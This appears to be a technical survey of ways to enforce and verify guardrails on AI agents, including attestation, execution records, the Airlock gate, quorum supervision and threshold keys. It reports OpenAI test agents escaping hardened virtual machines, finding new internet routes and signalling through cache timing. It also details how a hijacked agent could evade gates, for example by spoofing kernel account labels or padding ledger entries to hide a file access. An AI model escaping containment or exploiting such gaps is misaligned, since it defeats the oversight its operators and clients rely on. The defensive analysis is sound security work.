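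Suppose the bookkeeping firm runs the agent on an Intel server in its own office. The firm, which the client suspects of lying, then has the kind of access that the chip makers exclude from their guarantees. If it extracts the attestation key, it can sign a document with the right measurement and hash for a guardrail that never ran. The document will pass the client's three checks, and the client will have no technical way to tell it from a genuine one.

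A client might not even know that the server is in the firm's office. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) explains that an attestation certifies what code is running but not where. Intel addresses this with the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a separate signed statement in which a data-centre company confirms that a machine with a particular identifier belongs to it. Each attestation includes the machine's identifier, so the client can reject attestations from machines that no known company has endorsed. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, sets out a format for these statements. If the bookkeeping firm endorses its own server, the statement may be true, but it only confirms that the party who may be lying has the machine.

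An endorsement is also only as reliable as the company's inventory. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that a dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building, and that its endorsement would stay valid until it expired or the company updated its records. The draft standard recommends short validity periods, but Intel's software defaults to five years. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a stronger method that combines the chip maker's attestation with evidence from a second source of trust that the infrastructure owner controls. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach say this method can also verify the software that manages the virtual machines, which Intel's endorsement leaves out, but that it is harder to integrate.

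Some of this is reaching practical use. *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'* announces a check that a protected machine belongs to Google, and stresses that users must include the hosting provider in their trust model. AMD now lists mitigations for physical attacks among the features of its EPYC 9006 processors, a change from its position in 2025. The listing is not evidence that the mitigations would stop a particular attack.

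The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes another physical attack that works against both Intel's and AMD's systems. Tom's Hardware reports a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestations without physical access. Renting a machine from an independent provider therefore helps against a lying developer, but the client still has to trust that provider.

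### Checking a whole run

A proof of guardrail covers one response. The bookkeeping firm could give the client a valid proof for the message "I have paid the 400 euros" while making other payments through an unguarded copy of the agent. Those payments would have no proof, and the client would not know to ask for one.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, instead give an outsider a record of an entire run to check. Their design separates the planner, which is the AI agent, from three other components. The Gateway allows or refuses each action, the Effector carries out allowed actions, and the Recorder signs each event and links it to the one before. A signed contract states what the agent may do and for how long. A program called the validator then checks the record for five properties:

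- The run began with a Gateway approval under a contract that was in force.
- Each action with an outside effect has its own Gateway approval that covers it.
- No effect follows from a refused action.
- The signatures and the chain of hashes are intact.
- The recorded inputs and software versions match those declared for the run.

If the record passes, the Gateway signs a certificate. An outsider can also replay the run from the saved inputs, such as the invoice text, and check whether the result is the same.

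The validator can examine only what is in the record. Rhodes and Kang show that the record will include every lasting change within the system's declared boundary if four conditions hold. For the bookkeeping firm, they would mean the following:

1. The bank accepts payment orders only with the Effector's credentials.
2. Before it sends an order, the Effector reports it to the Recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
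3. No other credentials can move the money, including the owner's online-banking password.
4. Nobody has compromised the Recorder's signing key.

The second condition has two side effects. If the Recorder goes down, payments stop. The record may also contain a payment that the bank later rejected, because the Recorder seals each entry before the payment takes place.

Rhodes and Kang also bound the chance that an attacker gets the validator to accept a run that broke the rules. If the signatures and hashes are sound, this chance is at most a negligible amount plus

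ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

where ε_tc is the chance that an effect is missing from the record, ε_dep the chance that an input is undeclared, and ε_clock the chance of a clock fault. These values depend on how well the firm manages its passwords and machines, and cryptography cannot reduce them. If there is a 2 percent chance that an unrecorded payment goes through because someone at the firm kept a second bank login, the bound cannot be lower than 2 percent.

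The bound has no term for misuse of the Gateway's or the Recorder's key, because the theorem assumes both keys are safe. Rhodes and Kang also exclude a total compromise of the Recorder's sealing key from their guarantees. This is reasonable if the adversary is a hijacked agent or an outsider who alters the record later, but it is a serious gap if the operator is the adversary. A firm that holds both keys can forge an approval and its record, as a thief with ACP's root key could. It can also leave out a payment, and the validator will accept the result.

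The tests do not cover this case either. Rhodes and Kang, who work for the company AlphaBitCore, ran their prototype on a single machine, where it added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. They altered, reordered and deleted events in 10,000 trials, and in another 10,000 they had the Effector act without the Gateway's approval. The validator rejected all of these records and accepted all the unaltered ones. They acknowledge that this confirms that the mechanism works, not that the system is secure. The validator detected the unapproved actions because they still appeared in the record without an approval. It would have had no way to detect a payment that left no entry.

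To protect a client from a dishonest firm, someone other than the firm would have to hold the two keys. The firm could instead create the keys inside an attested enclave and keep them there, but then the client would again depend on the platform and on whoever has the hardware. More simply, the client could compare the record with a statement directly from the bank, a safeguard similar to the receipts in *Notarized Agents*.

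## When the host machine is hostile (Airlock)

An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine reaches the host (the physical computer's operating system and the software that creates virtual machines on it). If the gate is an ordinary program on the host, the agent can switch it off. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's own test agents had escaped hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual-machine programs, but others may remain.

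Researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft Azure Research designed *Airlock* (November 2026) for a host machine that may be hostile and may cooperate with the agent. This can happen without a dishonest administrator if the agent has taken over the host. The researchers also assume that the adversary controls everything in the agent's virtual machine, including its operating-system kernel.

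### Three places for the gate

Airlock compares three places to run the gate. Two use a protected virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system.

| Where the gate runs | If an intruder controls the agent's virtual machine | If the host is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| In software on the host | Gate survives unless the intruder escapes to the host | Gate fails |
| In the agent's own protected machine | Gate fails | Gate survives |
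| In a second protected machine | Gate survives | Gate survives |

Airlock uses a second protected machine and relies on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which a small piece of firmware controls which memory each protected machine can reach. The host still allocates memory and processor time. An intruder could defeat this arrangement through a flaw in the gate's software, the firmware or the chip.

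When the gate runs on a separate server, as in aiAuthZ, somebody has to close the host's other network exits. Airlock gives the agent's machine no network card or disk of its own, so everything the agent sends or stores has to go through the gate's machine.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform that isolates agents, models and user data by nesting protected environments. The Airlock researchers suggest nesting as an alternative for AMD's chips, where their own design would be harder to build. They also propose moving the gate's work to a network card with its own processor, an approach Nvidia is promoting.

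### How a payment order leaves the machine

Airlock adapts OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime for confining agents. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's owner has allowed the agent to contact the bank, and the agent now wants to send a payment order:

1. A small program beside the agent, called the broker, intercepts the attempt to connect and forwards it to the gate's machine.
2. The gate checks the destination and the type of web request against the owner's network policy.
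3. If the policy allows the connection, the gate records it in an outside ledger and waits for confirmation.
4. The gate opens the connection through its own network card.
5. The agent's order contains a fake access key, which the gate replaces with the real one before forwarding the order.

An intruder who takes over the broker can invent any request, but the gate still checks each one. The intruder can't connect to the gate's control software, because that software opens connections to the agent's machine but accepts none from it.

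The real key never enters the agent's machine unless an outside service sends it back. Some services repeat parts of a request in their replies, which could reveal the key to the agent. The researchers note that keys tied to a particular holder reduce this risk.

The network policy doesn't cover a payment's amount or recipient, so a hijacked agent could order a payment of 4,000 euros to a thief through the bank's permitted address, and the gate would add the real key to the order. The researchers' guarantees don't cover misuse of permitted services, but they say Airlock can work alongside rules on individual tool calls. The firm would have to enforce its 500-euro limit in the gate's machine or at the bank.

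### How the agent opens a file

When the agent opens an invoice, the kernel of its virtual machine sends a file request to the gate's machine, which holds the disk. A policy engine there decides whether to allow the request, and a file server carries it out if allowed. The server exposes only one directory to the agent's machine and does not follow links that lead out of it, so a crafted path cannot reach the gate's own files.

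The policy engine applies rules in layers. A basic set loads before the agent's machine starts, and the owner's policy for the agent can only narrow it. Each layer names the user account it covers, and a request must satisfy every layer that covers its sender. The engine refuses requests from accounts that no layer covers.

The engine gets the sender's account from the agent's kernel, which an intruder may control under the threat model. By this description, an intruder could label the agent's request as coming from a system process. The engine would then apply the basic rules for system processes and skip the owner's narrower rules for the agent. If the firm wants to keep its payroll file from a fully compromised agent machine, it would need to deny access to the file in the basic rules or keep it out of the shared directory. The paper reports no test of this case.

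### Taking the host out of the data path

In an ordinary virtual machine, the host supplies the disk and the network connection, and each request passes through memory that both can use. Standard protected machines keep this arrangement because, as *CAEC* (2025) explains, their memory is either private to one machine or shared with the host. Two protected machines can therefore exchange data only through memory the host can read.

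Encrypting the data would keep it from a curious host but would not prevent collusion. A hostile agent can write a client's records unencrypted into the memory it shares with the host, and the host can send them anywhere. To prevent this, the agent's machine must share no memory with the host.

*CAEC* adds memory that several protected machines can share but the host cannot access. Sharing memory this way takes up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting every message. *Sharing is caring* (2026) adds rules about which protected machines may communicate. The firmware enforces the rules, and an attestation reports them to outsiders.

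In Airlock, the agent's machine and the gate's machine each give the firmware a rule that identifies the other by the fingerprint of its starting software. If the rules match, the firmware opens a shared memory area for the two machines and removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host. Neither the agent nor the host can change the rules afterwards.

The machines must also notify each other when a request or reply is waiting. Normally the host delivers these signals, so it could forge them or learn when the agent is active. In Airlock, the firmware delivers them directly and rejects forgeries from the host. The interrupt hardware on the test board still lets the host see that a signal is on its way, but the researchers expect a newer interrupt controller to hide this.

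### What the host can still do

The host controls when each protected machine runs, so it can delay or stop the firm's payments. Airlock does not guarantee availability. When nothing else happens, the gate writes a "heartbeat" record to the outside ledger every ten seconds. An auditor can infer from a missing heartbeat that recording has stopped, but not whether the host paused the gate, the network failed or an intruder took over.

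The host and the agent can still communicate through side effects. The agent's machine occasionally needs the host to simulate a device setting, and a hostile agent could encode data in the values or timing of those requests. It could also slow down a shared part of the processor in a pattern the host can measure. Engadget reports that OpenAI's test agents communicated in a similar way, by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long the contents took to load.

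The researchers do not estimate how fast such a channel would be. At an assumed rate of one bit per second, a 22-character bank account number (176 bits as ordinary text) would leak in about three minutes, while a one-megabyte file of client records would take more than 90 days. Slow channels are therefore most dangerous for short secrets such as access keys, which is a good reason to keep those keys off the agent's machine.

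Stored data needs separate protection because the memory protections do not prevent a hostile host from altering the disk or replacing its contents with an older copy. For example, the host might restore a supplier list that still includes a dismissed supplier. The gate also loads its basic file rules from disk, so they may be exposed in the same way. The researchers tested Airlock with ShieldFS, a storage system that encrypts the disk and detects older copies by registering each saved state with an outside service.

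### What the firm must still trust

The guarantees depend on the following:

- **Chip and firmware.** They have to keep the machines' memory separate. The researchers exclude physical attacks.
- **The gate's machine.** This includes its kernel, policy engines, file server and logging service, all of which must handle hostile requests correctly.
- **The user who writes the policy.** If the owner allows a website where anyone can post files, the agent can publish the clients' invoices there.
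- **The path by which policies and credentials arrive.** Anyone who can impersonate the owner on this path can load a policy that allows everything.
- **The verifier's list of expected fingerprints.** An outsider with the wrong list may accept an altered gate. The outsider must also confirm that the attestation is recent.

Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of code to existing software, and some of those lines are in components that nobody has to trust. But the gate's machine also runs a complete Linux kernel and OpenShell's control software. Anderson's panel wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely, and this gate is far too large for that. Airlock partly makes up for the gate's size by allowing the agent's machine to send it only file requests and socket messages.

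### What survives if the gate fails

An intruder who takes over the gate's machine ends enforcement, obtains the real credentials and can falsify later log entries. The gate protects earlier entries by continually copying its log to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft online service that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones.

The gate collects file records for two seconds by default and then sends them as one ledger entry. The entry contains a single fingerprint computed from all the records, and as many of the records as fit. The gate opens each new secure web connection only after the ledger has confirmed its record. An intruder who takes over the gate can therefore hide the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address look-ups, but not any earlier secure connection.

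Detecting that someone deleted a record is easier than recovering its contents. If the intruder wipes the local log, the ledger still shows how many records each entry covered and which agent they belonged to, so an auditor can detect the deletion. But an entry holds at most 8 KiB (8,192 bytes), or about 40 records if they average 200 bytes each. If an agent opened 300 files within two seconds, the contents of about 260 records would exist only on the gate's machine, where the intruder could erase them. The fingerprint could confirm that a backup was genuine, but it cannot restore the missing records.

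An attacker could exploit the size limit. The gate adds records to an entry in order, so a hijacked agent could fill it by opening hundreds of harmless files just before the payroll file. If the attacker later took over the gate and deleted the local log, the auditor would know that records were missing but not that one concerned the payroll file. A larger entry limit, or several ledger entries for a busy period, would make this harder.

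Even a complete log may lack details the firm needs in a dispute. For secure connections, it records the destination and the time but not the contents. Several payment orders could go through one connection to the bank, and the log would not show their amounts, so the firm would have to get them from the bank.

The second fallback applies if the agent reaches the network without going through the gate. The agent then has only the fake keys, so, as with aiAuthZ's credential broker, it can't pay anyone but can still send out client records it has already read. The gate's log would not show the transfer, but it should show which files the agent had opened, so the firm can work out which clients to warn.

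### What the prototype measured

No commercial processor with Arm's CCA was available when the researchers built Airlock. They used an emulator to check that the software worked, and they measured its speed on a Radxa development board, which lacks the relevant hardware protections and imitates them in software. The measurements are therefore estimates of Airlock's speed on a processor with CCA.

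| Operation | Comparison | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal between two protected machines and back | 38.5 microseconds through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | Sockets within one machine | 51 to 70 percent lower |
| Small direct file writes | Disk attached to the agent's machine | 13 percent lower throughput |
| Small writes, each forced to disk at once | Disk attached to the agent's machine | 35 percent lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |
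| Average agent task, without the ledger | 85.7 seconds with everything in one machine | 91.4 seconds |

The loss of socket throughput would usually not limit internet traffic, because even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, exceeds the 2.5 that the board's network port can carry. The slowdown in writes that must reach the disk immediately is more serious, and the paper's headline figure of under 15 percent for file performance excludes it. It matters for databases, which often force each transaction to disk. The agent's ordinary reads from memory were within 1 percent of normal speed.

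For the last row, the researchers ran 12 tasks six times in each configuration, with an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol. The time spent on the local machine rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but the agent spent most of each task waiting for the model. The outside ledger raised the average task time to 95.0 seconds, because each new secure connection waited about a quarter of a second and a task opened about 15 of them. A bookkeeping firm would hardly notice this delay, but a ledger outage would stop its payments because the gate could not open new secure connections.

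On this board, ShieldFS disk protection cut the speed of large reads from 112 to 14 megabytes per second, even without Airlock. The researchers attribute this to the board's lack of encryption hardware and expect a much smaller slowdown on current processors.

None of these experiments measured security. The researchers did not set an agent to attack the gate, and they could not have tested Arm's hardware isolation on that board anyway. They argue from the design that Airlock contains the agent, and the argument is fairly convincing for the paths they list. OpenAI's tests give reason for caution, because its agents found flaws in virtual machines the company had already hardened. A similar test of Airlock's file server, which has to interpret thousands of requests from a hostile kernel, would be more informative than another speed measurement.

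### If the operator also writes the policy

Airlock protects the policy's author from both the agent and the host. If the bookkeeping firm rents a server for its own accounts, the server's owner can't read the gate's memory or change the gate's rules.

The situation is different when the money belongs to a client. The firm cannot read the gate's memory through the host, but it can load a permissive policy through the authenticated path. The hardware will then protect that policy from interference as well as it would a strict one. AI companies are in a similar position when they confine their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Running those controls in an Airlock machine would make them harder for an escaped agent to switch off, but OpenAI could still change the rules.

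Airlock makes such a policy change easier to detect. The gate records every policy it loads, with a fingerprint, and sends these records to the outside ledger. If the firm loosened its policy for an hour and then restored it, an auditor could see both changes and which actions occurred between them. The Open Agent Passport's log entries omit the policy version, so an auditor could not learn this from them.

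The client benefits only if the firm cannot destroy the ledger. Microsoft's *Azure confidential ledger FAQ* recommends the service where a "rogue employee" might try to alter or remove old records. But Microsoft also says that customers create the ledger in their own cloud subscription and that administrators can delete it, after which nobody can recover the data. In an undated announcement, Microsoft said that a single administrator could request deletion and that it planned a feature requiring approval from several. That would help against one dishonest employee, but the firm's owner could appoint all the administrators.

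The ledger returns a signed receipt for each entry, and Microsoft advises customers to keep the receipts for critical transactions. Airlock stores the receipts next to the log on the gate's machine, which the firm also controls. If the gate sent the client a copy of every entry and its receipt, the client would still have evidence even if the firm deleted the ledger. Or the client could own the ledger and give the firm's gate permission only to add entries. Either way, the client would still depend on Microsoft's service and the Intel enclaves it runs in.

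To prevent a bad policy, and not only detect it, the client has to control something the firm needs. The client could withhold its bank's access key until an attestation shows that the expected gate is running, then send the key directly to the gate's machine, so the firm could never copy it and use it elsewhere. But if the firm could still load new policies, it could later loosen the rules and let the gate use the key under them. The client would also have to approve each policy change, and the firm could then no longer correct a mistaken rule while the client was unavailable.

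## Dividing a trusted role among several parties (consensus-run supervision of computing jobs)

If the client has to approve every policy change, the bookkeeping firm can no longer loosen the rules alone. A designer can divide other roles in the same way, so that an attacker has to take over several parties instead of one. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) applies this approach to agents that run simulations on shared supercomputers. A single command from such an agent can commit thousands of machine-hours, and it runs with the full authority of the scientist whose account the agent uses.

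Metere's threat model names several adversaries:

- a hijacked agent
- an intruder on the gateway host, the computer that runs the agent and its gate
- intruders on the nodes, the machines that do the computing
- a minority of dishonest coordinators, the servers that jointly decide which processes may keep running
- an outsider who can connect to the coordinators over the network

The design still trusts a hardware signing device in each machine. Metere's company, Enclawed, sells this device.

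### Three controls on one job

Suppose an agent wants to start a simulation that runs as 16 cooperating processes. The launch gate first checks the command's program, number of processes and machines, and running time against the site's policy. It refuses any command it cannot fully parse. It doesn't use a language model, so an auditor can repeat each decision.

The coordinators keep a shared ledger of the processes in the job, the policy in force and the current leases, which are permissions that last a few seconds. Each process regularly sends the coordinators a message, signed by its machine's hardware device, that reports whether the device has detected tampering. If it hasn't, the coordinators grant the process a new lease. If it has, they expel the process.

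A supervisor program starts each process and checks its lease every tenth of a second. It pauses the process if the lease runs out, resumes it when a new lease arrives, and kills it if the coordinators have expelled it. If the coordinators cannot agree, no process gets a new lease and the whole job pauses.

These controls cover only jobs started through Metere's launcher programs. The original launchers remain because the design avoids changes to the supercomputer. An intruder on the gateway host could therefore use the scientist's credentials to submit a job directly, and the supercomputer's scheduler would not check for a lease. Metere relies on other Enclawed controls to handle launches outside the agent's command tool, but an intruder on that host may control those too.

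The supervisor also runs under the same account as the job, so an intruder in that account can stop the supervisor and leave the job running without a lease. The ledger shows that the lease lapsed, so somebody can detect this, but nothing prevents it. A site could run the supervisor under a separate account, but this needs administrator privileges, which the standard installation avoids.

### How many coordinators must agree

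The classical theory of agreement asks how large a group must be if f of its n members may fail in arbitrary ways, including telling different members different things. The group cannot wait for everyone, because f members may never answer, so it has to act on n − f signatures. Any two sets of n − f members have at least this many members in common:

2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

An honest member never signs two conflicting decisions, so the members in common must include at least one honest member to rule out a conflict. This requires n − 2f > f, so the group needs at least 3f + 1 members, or four to tolerate one arbitrary failure.

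Metere's coordinators accept a decision when q of them have signed it, where

q = n − ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. When n = 3f + 1, this gives the classical number, 2f + 1. The rule also works for other group sizes, with different trade-offs:

| Coordinators | Signatures needed | Dishonest coordinators tolerated without conflicting decisions | Absent coordinators tolerated without stopping |
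|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Groups of two or three coordinators do not contradict the theory, because they give up the ability to continue after a failure. Metere accepts this because a paused simulation is usually safe. The paper's goal that 2f + 1 honest coordinators agree to every lease is stated too strongly, because with four coordinators only three have to sign, and one of those three may be dishonest.

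Approving a single payment is easier, and two approvals from three holders can be enough. That rule can fail if the firm's account has money for only one of two payments. If Anna approves the first, Ben approves the second, and a dishonest third holder signs both, each payment has two approvals and the rule doesn't settle which should go through. With four holders and three required approvals, at least two holders would have to sign both payments for both to pass. If only one holder is dishonest, at least one of those two is honest and would refuse to sign the second payment. Under the two-of-three rule, the bank has to put the payments in order itself.

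Metere also wants to prove who cheated. The runtime builds on Tendermint, an agreement protocol in which dishonest members can vote for one decision in one round and a conflicting one in a later round. Because they never sign two votes in the same round, their votes don't prove they cheated. Metere adds a final signature that names the decision but not the round. If two conflicting decisions both pass, at least 2q − n coordinators must have signed both, which means at least two culprits when there are four coordinators. Anyone with the list of coordinators can check this. An exhaustive check of a simplified model found no exception in about 90 million states, but the model covered only one decision and two rounds of voting.

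### What the attacks tested

Metere ran eleven attacks and one undisturbed baseline on a simulation with 16 processes and four coordinators. When two coordinators crashed, all 16 processes paused after 3.2 seconds and resumed 1.3 seconds after the coordinators restarted.

Two further tests each used two dishonest coordinators, one more than a group of four tolerates. In one, the two signed conflicting decisions. Their signatures served as evidence against them, the ledger recorded their expulsion, and the job continued. In the other, they withheld their votes, and the job paused and did not resume. Refusing to sign leaves no evidence, so an operator would have had to work out what was wrong. No test used three dishonest coordinators, who could have reached the quorum by themselves.

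Metere also tested the launch gate with 16 agents running on a small language model. Some received instructions to start forbidden jobs. Over five runs, these agents tried 24 times, and the gate blocked every attempt while allowing all 108 legitimate launches. In separate measurements, supervision added about three seconds to a job's start-up and did not measurably slow the computation.

All the coordinators and processes ran on one computer. The attacks therefore show that the software follows the quorum rule, but they provide no evidence that coordinators on separate machines would fail independently. The attackers also followed fixed scripts, and Metere wrote both the scripts and the software.

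### Results that the site has to check

A hijacked agent can do more harm by falsifying a simulation than by wasting computer time. If it changes one number in the input, the output still looks normal, and engineers might approve an unsafe aircraft or reactor on the strength of it. Metere's runtime controls which program runs, but not what the program computes or what the agent reports. For important work, the paper leaves four checks to the site:

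1. The site sets the input files and parameters itself.
2. It runs the job under an account that the agent cannot use.
3. It recalculates each result from the program's own output instead of accepting the agent's report.
4. It independently verifies every number that will inform a decision.

The agent tests show why these checks matter. Each agent had to measure the pressure of a simulated fluid at a given temperature. In one run, 12 of the 16 agents left out the temperature setting, so their simulations ran at the default temperature. Even in the most successful run, only five agents reported a pressure within 1 percent of the correct value. None of these errors broke the launch policy, so there was no reason for the gate or the coordinators to intervene.

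### When three holders count as one

Threshold authorisation applies the same idea to keys and approvals: an action needs the approval of at least t of n holders. Suppose the bookkeeping firm requires two of three holders to approve each payment, and each holder has a 5 percent chance of being compromised in a given year. If the three are independent, the chance that an attacker controls at least two is

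3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or 0.725 percent, about a seventh of the risk with a single holder. If one administrator controls all three accounts and has the same 5 percent chance of being compromised, the risk remains 5 percent.

Partial dependence also raises the risk. Suppose each holder's 5 percent chance of compromise includes a 1 percent chance of an event that compromises all three, such as a poisoned update to software they share. The rule then has about a 1.47 percent chance of failing, twice the figure for independent holders.

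An AI agent is a poor choice for one of the three signers. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a rule for releasing agent payments that requires the assistant agent's signature and one more, from either the human customer or an underwriter that insures the payment. If an attacker has already hijacked the agent with a forged invoice, they need only one of the other two signatures. If each of those signers independently has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the attacker has a 9.75 percent chance of getting at least one, which is worse than the 5 percent risk with a single human holder.

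Wu, Wang and Zhang (*Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, 2026) offer a method for finding such dependencies. They count components as one trust domain if they share an administrator, update authority or key owner. Then they list every route to the action, including updates, recovery and overrides, and look for the smallest groups of domains that can complete one. In a protocol from their own company, the normal route needs five domains, but replacing a certificate reduces the number to three.

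The method raises two problems when applied to Metere's runtime. In the standard installation, every component, including the coordinators, runs under the account of the user who starts the job. The coordinators' hardware devices will sign for any program running under that account. An intruder who controls the account could therefore use several coordinators' keys, if the account has access to their machines. Each device records every request, which helps with detection but does not stop the intruder.

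The second problem is that, as the paper describes it, one administrator's approval is enough to add or remove a coordinator. Someone who stole an administrator's key could add two new coordinators and then remove the original four. The honest coordinators would record all six changes because each carries a valid approval. Metere reports no test of this attack. Requiring several administrators to approve changes to the group would make it harder, provided the administrators are also independent.

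### Shares of a key, or a counter in front of one

A firm can require two approvals for a payment and still leave one component that can sign it alone. In a common arrangement, a rule engine checks and counts the approvals, then signs the payment with one complete master key. Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, calls the engine and the key "a single point whose compromise bypasses the quorum entirely".

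In true threshold signing, no component ever has the complete key. The method usually starts from secret sharing, which a line can illustrate. Suppose the secret is 7, the value of the line y = 7 + 3x at x = 0. Three holders receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. Real systems use very large numbers. Each holder uses its share to compute part of the signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature without the key being reassembled.

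This protection depends on how the firm creates the key. If one machine generates it and then distributes the shares, whoever controls that machine can keep a copy. Porechna therefore requires that no participant or trusted component can authorise alone at any point, including during setup.

In Porechna's own design, the dual gate, each holder signs the payment with its own ordinary key rather than a common one, and also contributes a value computed from a separate secret share. The party that moves the money checks both. A thief who has copied enough signing keys still lacks the shares, unless the holders have already revealed them by approving another operation that uses the same shares. Porechna proves these properties under stated assumptions, including that the party that moves the money performs the checks.

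| Design | Complete key | What an attacker needs | What the bank must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold signing | Nobody holds it | Shares of t holders | One ordinary signature |
| Several ordinary signatures | No common key | Keys of t holders | t signatures and the counting rule |
| Dual gate | No common key | Keys and secret shares of t holders | t signatures and the combined shares |
| Rule engine with a master key | In one component | Keys of t approvers, or control of that component | One ordinary signature |

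The rule engine is still attractive because it works with banks and networks that accept only one signature. It also makes changing the signature scheme fairly easy, since the firm can replace the master key and keep the same approval process. With threshold signing, the firm would have to replace the shares and most of the protocol. This matters now because organisations are preparing for quantum computers that could break today's signatures. A firm that chooses the rule engine should list it as a trusted component, however many people approve each payment.

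An auditor can tell from separate signatures which holders approved a payment, but a combined threshold signature may hide this.

### Delay, absence and the emergency key

Dividing a trusted role among several parties slows work, mostly because people have to respond. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for approving robots' actions, notes that waiting for supervisors may take longer than the cryptography. It suggests that a supervisor could approve a class of low-risk actions in advance for one mission, while each high-risk approval specifies the exact robot, action and expiry time. The bookkeeping firm could similarly approve its monthly rent payments once a year, with a fixed recipient and amount.

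The choice of t also determines how often absent holders block a payment. Suppose each of the three holders has a 5 percent chance of being compromised and, separately, a 5 percent chance of being unreachable when the firm needs an approval:

| Approvals required | Attacker controls enough holders | Too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
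| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring approval from two of three holders protects against both compromise and absence better than relying on a single holder, provided that the holders are independent. Absences often aren't independent, since colleagues may all be away over the same holiday. A compromised holder can also refuse to approve anything.

Metere found in one test that a strict signing rule can stop a healthy system. The software promoted a machine to coordinator before its coordinator program was ready. The group then had three members, all of which had to sign, so everything stopped until the new machine came up. Metere then required each machine to show that it is ready before it joins.

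After a few such stoppages, a firm will want an emergency key that can make a payment alone. Suppose the owner keeps one in a drawer, and it also has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. An attacker can now succeed through the holders or through the drawer, so the risk is

1 − (1 − 0.00725) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.0569

or 5.7 percent. This is worse than having one holder and no quorum at all. The same applies if the bank will replace all three holders' keys on the strength of one phone call from the owner.

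A safer emergency power would let one person stop payments but not make them. If the firm also needs to pay in an emergency, the bank could cap emergency payments at a small daily amount, or delay them and notify all three holders. Reserve holders would reduce the need for an emergency key, but if any two holders can approve a payment, each one added gives an attacker another target.

### Failures that the holders share

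Dividing a role among several holders doesn't correct a mistaken rule that they all apply faithfully. If the policy author typed a spending limit of 5,000 euros instead of 500, all three holders can follow the rule and approve a payment of 4,000 euros. Metere's coordinators have the same weakness. They agree on which policy is in force, and the ledger records a fingerprint of it, but the policy can still be wrong.

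He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, examine groups of AI models that vote on whether to allow an action. In their example, the models all receive the same evidence, follow the voting procedure and correctly sign their approval of a change that breaks a security boundary. The classical theory counts only members who break the protocol, and none of these do. Let f be the number of dishonest members and e the number of honest members who make the same mistake. A bad action can then pass whenever

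f + e ≥ q

With four members and a quorum of three, two mistaken members and one dishonest one are enough to reach a wrong decision, as are three mistaken members with no attacker. He and Yu expect such mistakes to coincide when the models share training data, prompts, tools or evidence, and argue that designers should measure how often this happens. Metere agrees and has the coordinators record only facts that they can verify from signatures. This avoids the problem for leases but not for questions of judgement.

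Shared software can also cause several holders to fail at once. In an early run of Metere's system, 16 agents on one computer each tried to take control of the same hardware device, and all 16 halted. That failure was safe, but a flaw in how the coordinators check signatures could make them all fail unsafely. Independently written programs would help somewhat, but He and Yu point out that an experiment by Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program can still fail together.

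The three Bybit signers had separate keys but relied on the same false web page. A trusted display like the one in *Approve What, Exactly?* would prevent that deception, because its gateway builds the approval card from the call it will later execute. But if all three signers used the same gateway, an intruder there could deceive them all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends stronger authorisation, with fewer shared ways to fail, for actions with more serious consequences. For a large payment to a new supplier, one signer could check the invoice against the firm's own order, a second could phone the supplier on a number the firm already had, and the third could read the account number from a display that neither of the others uses.
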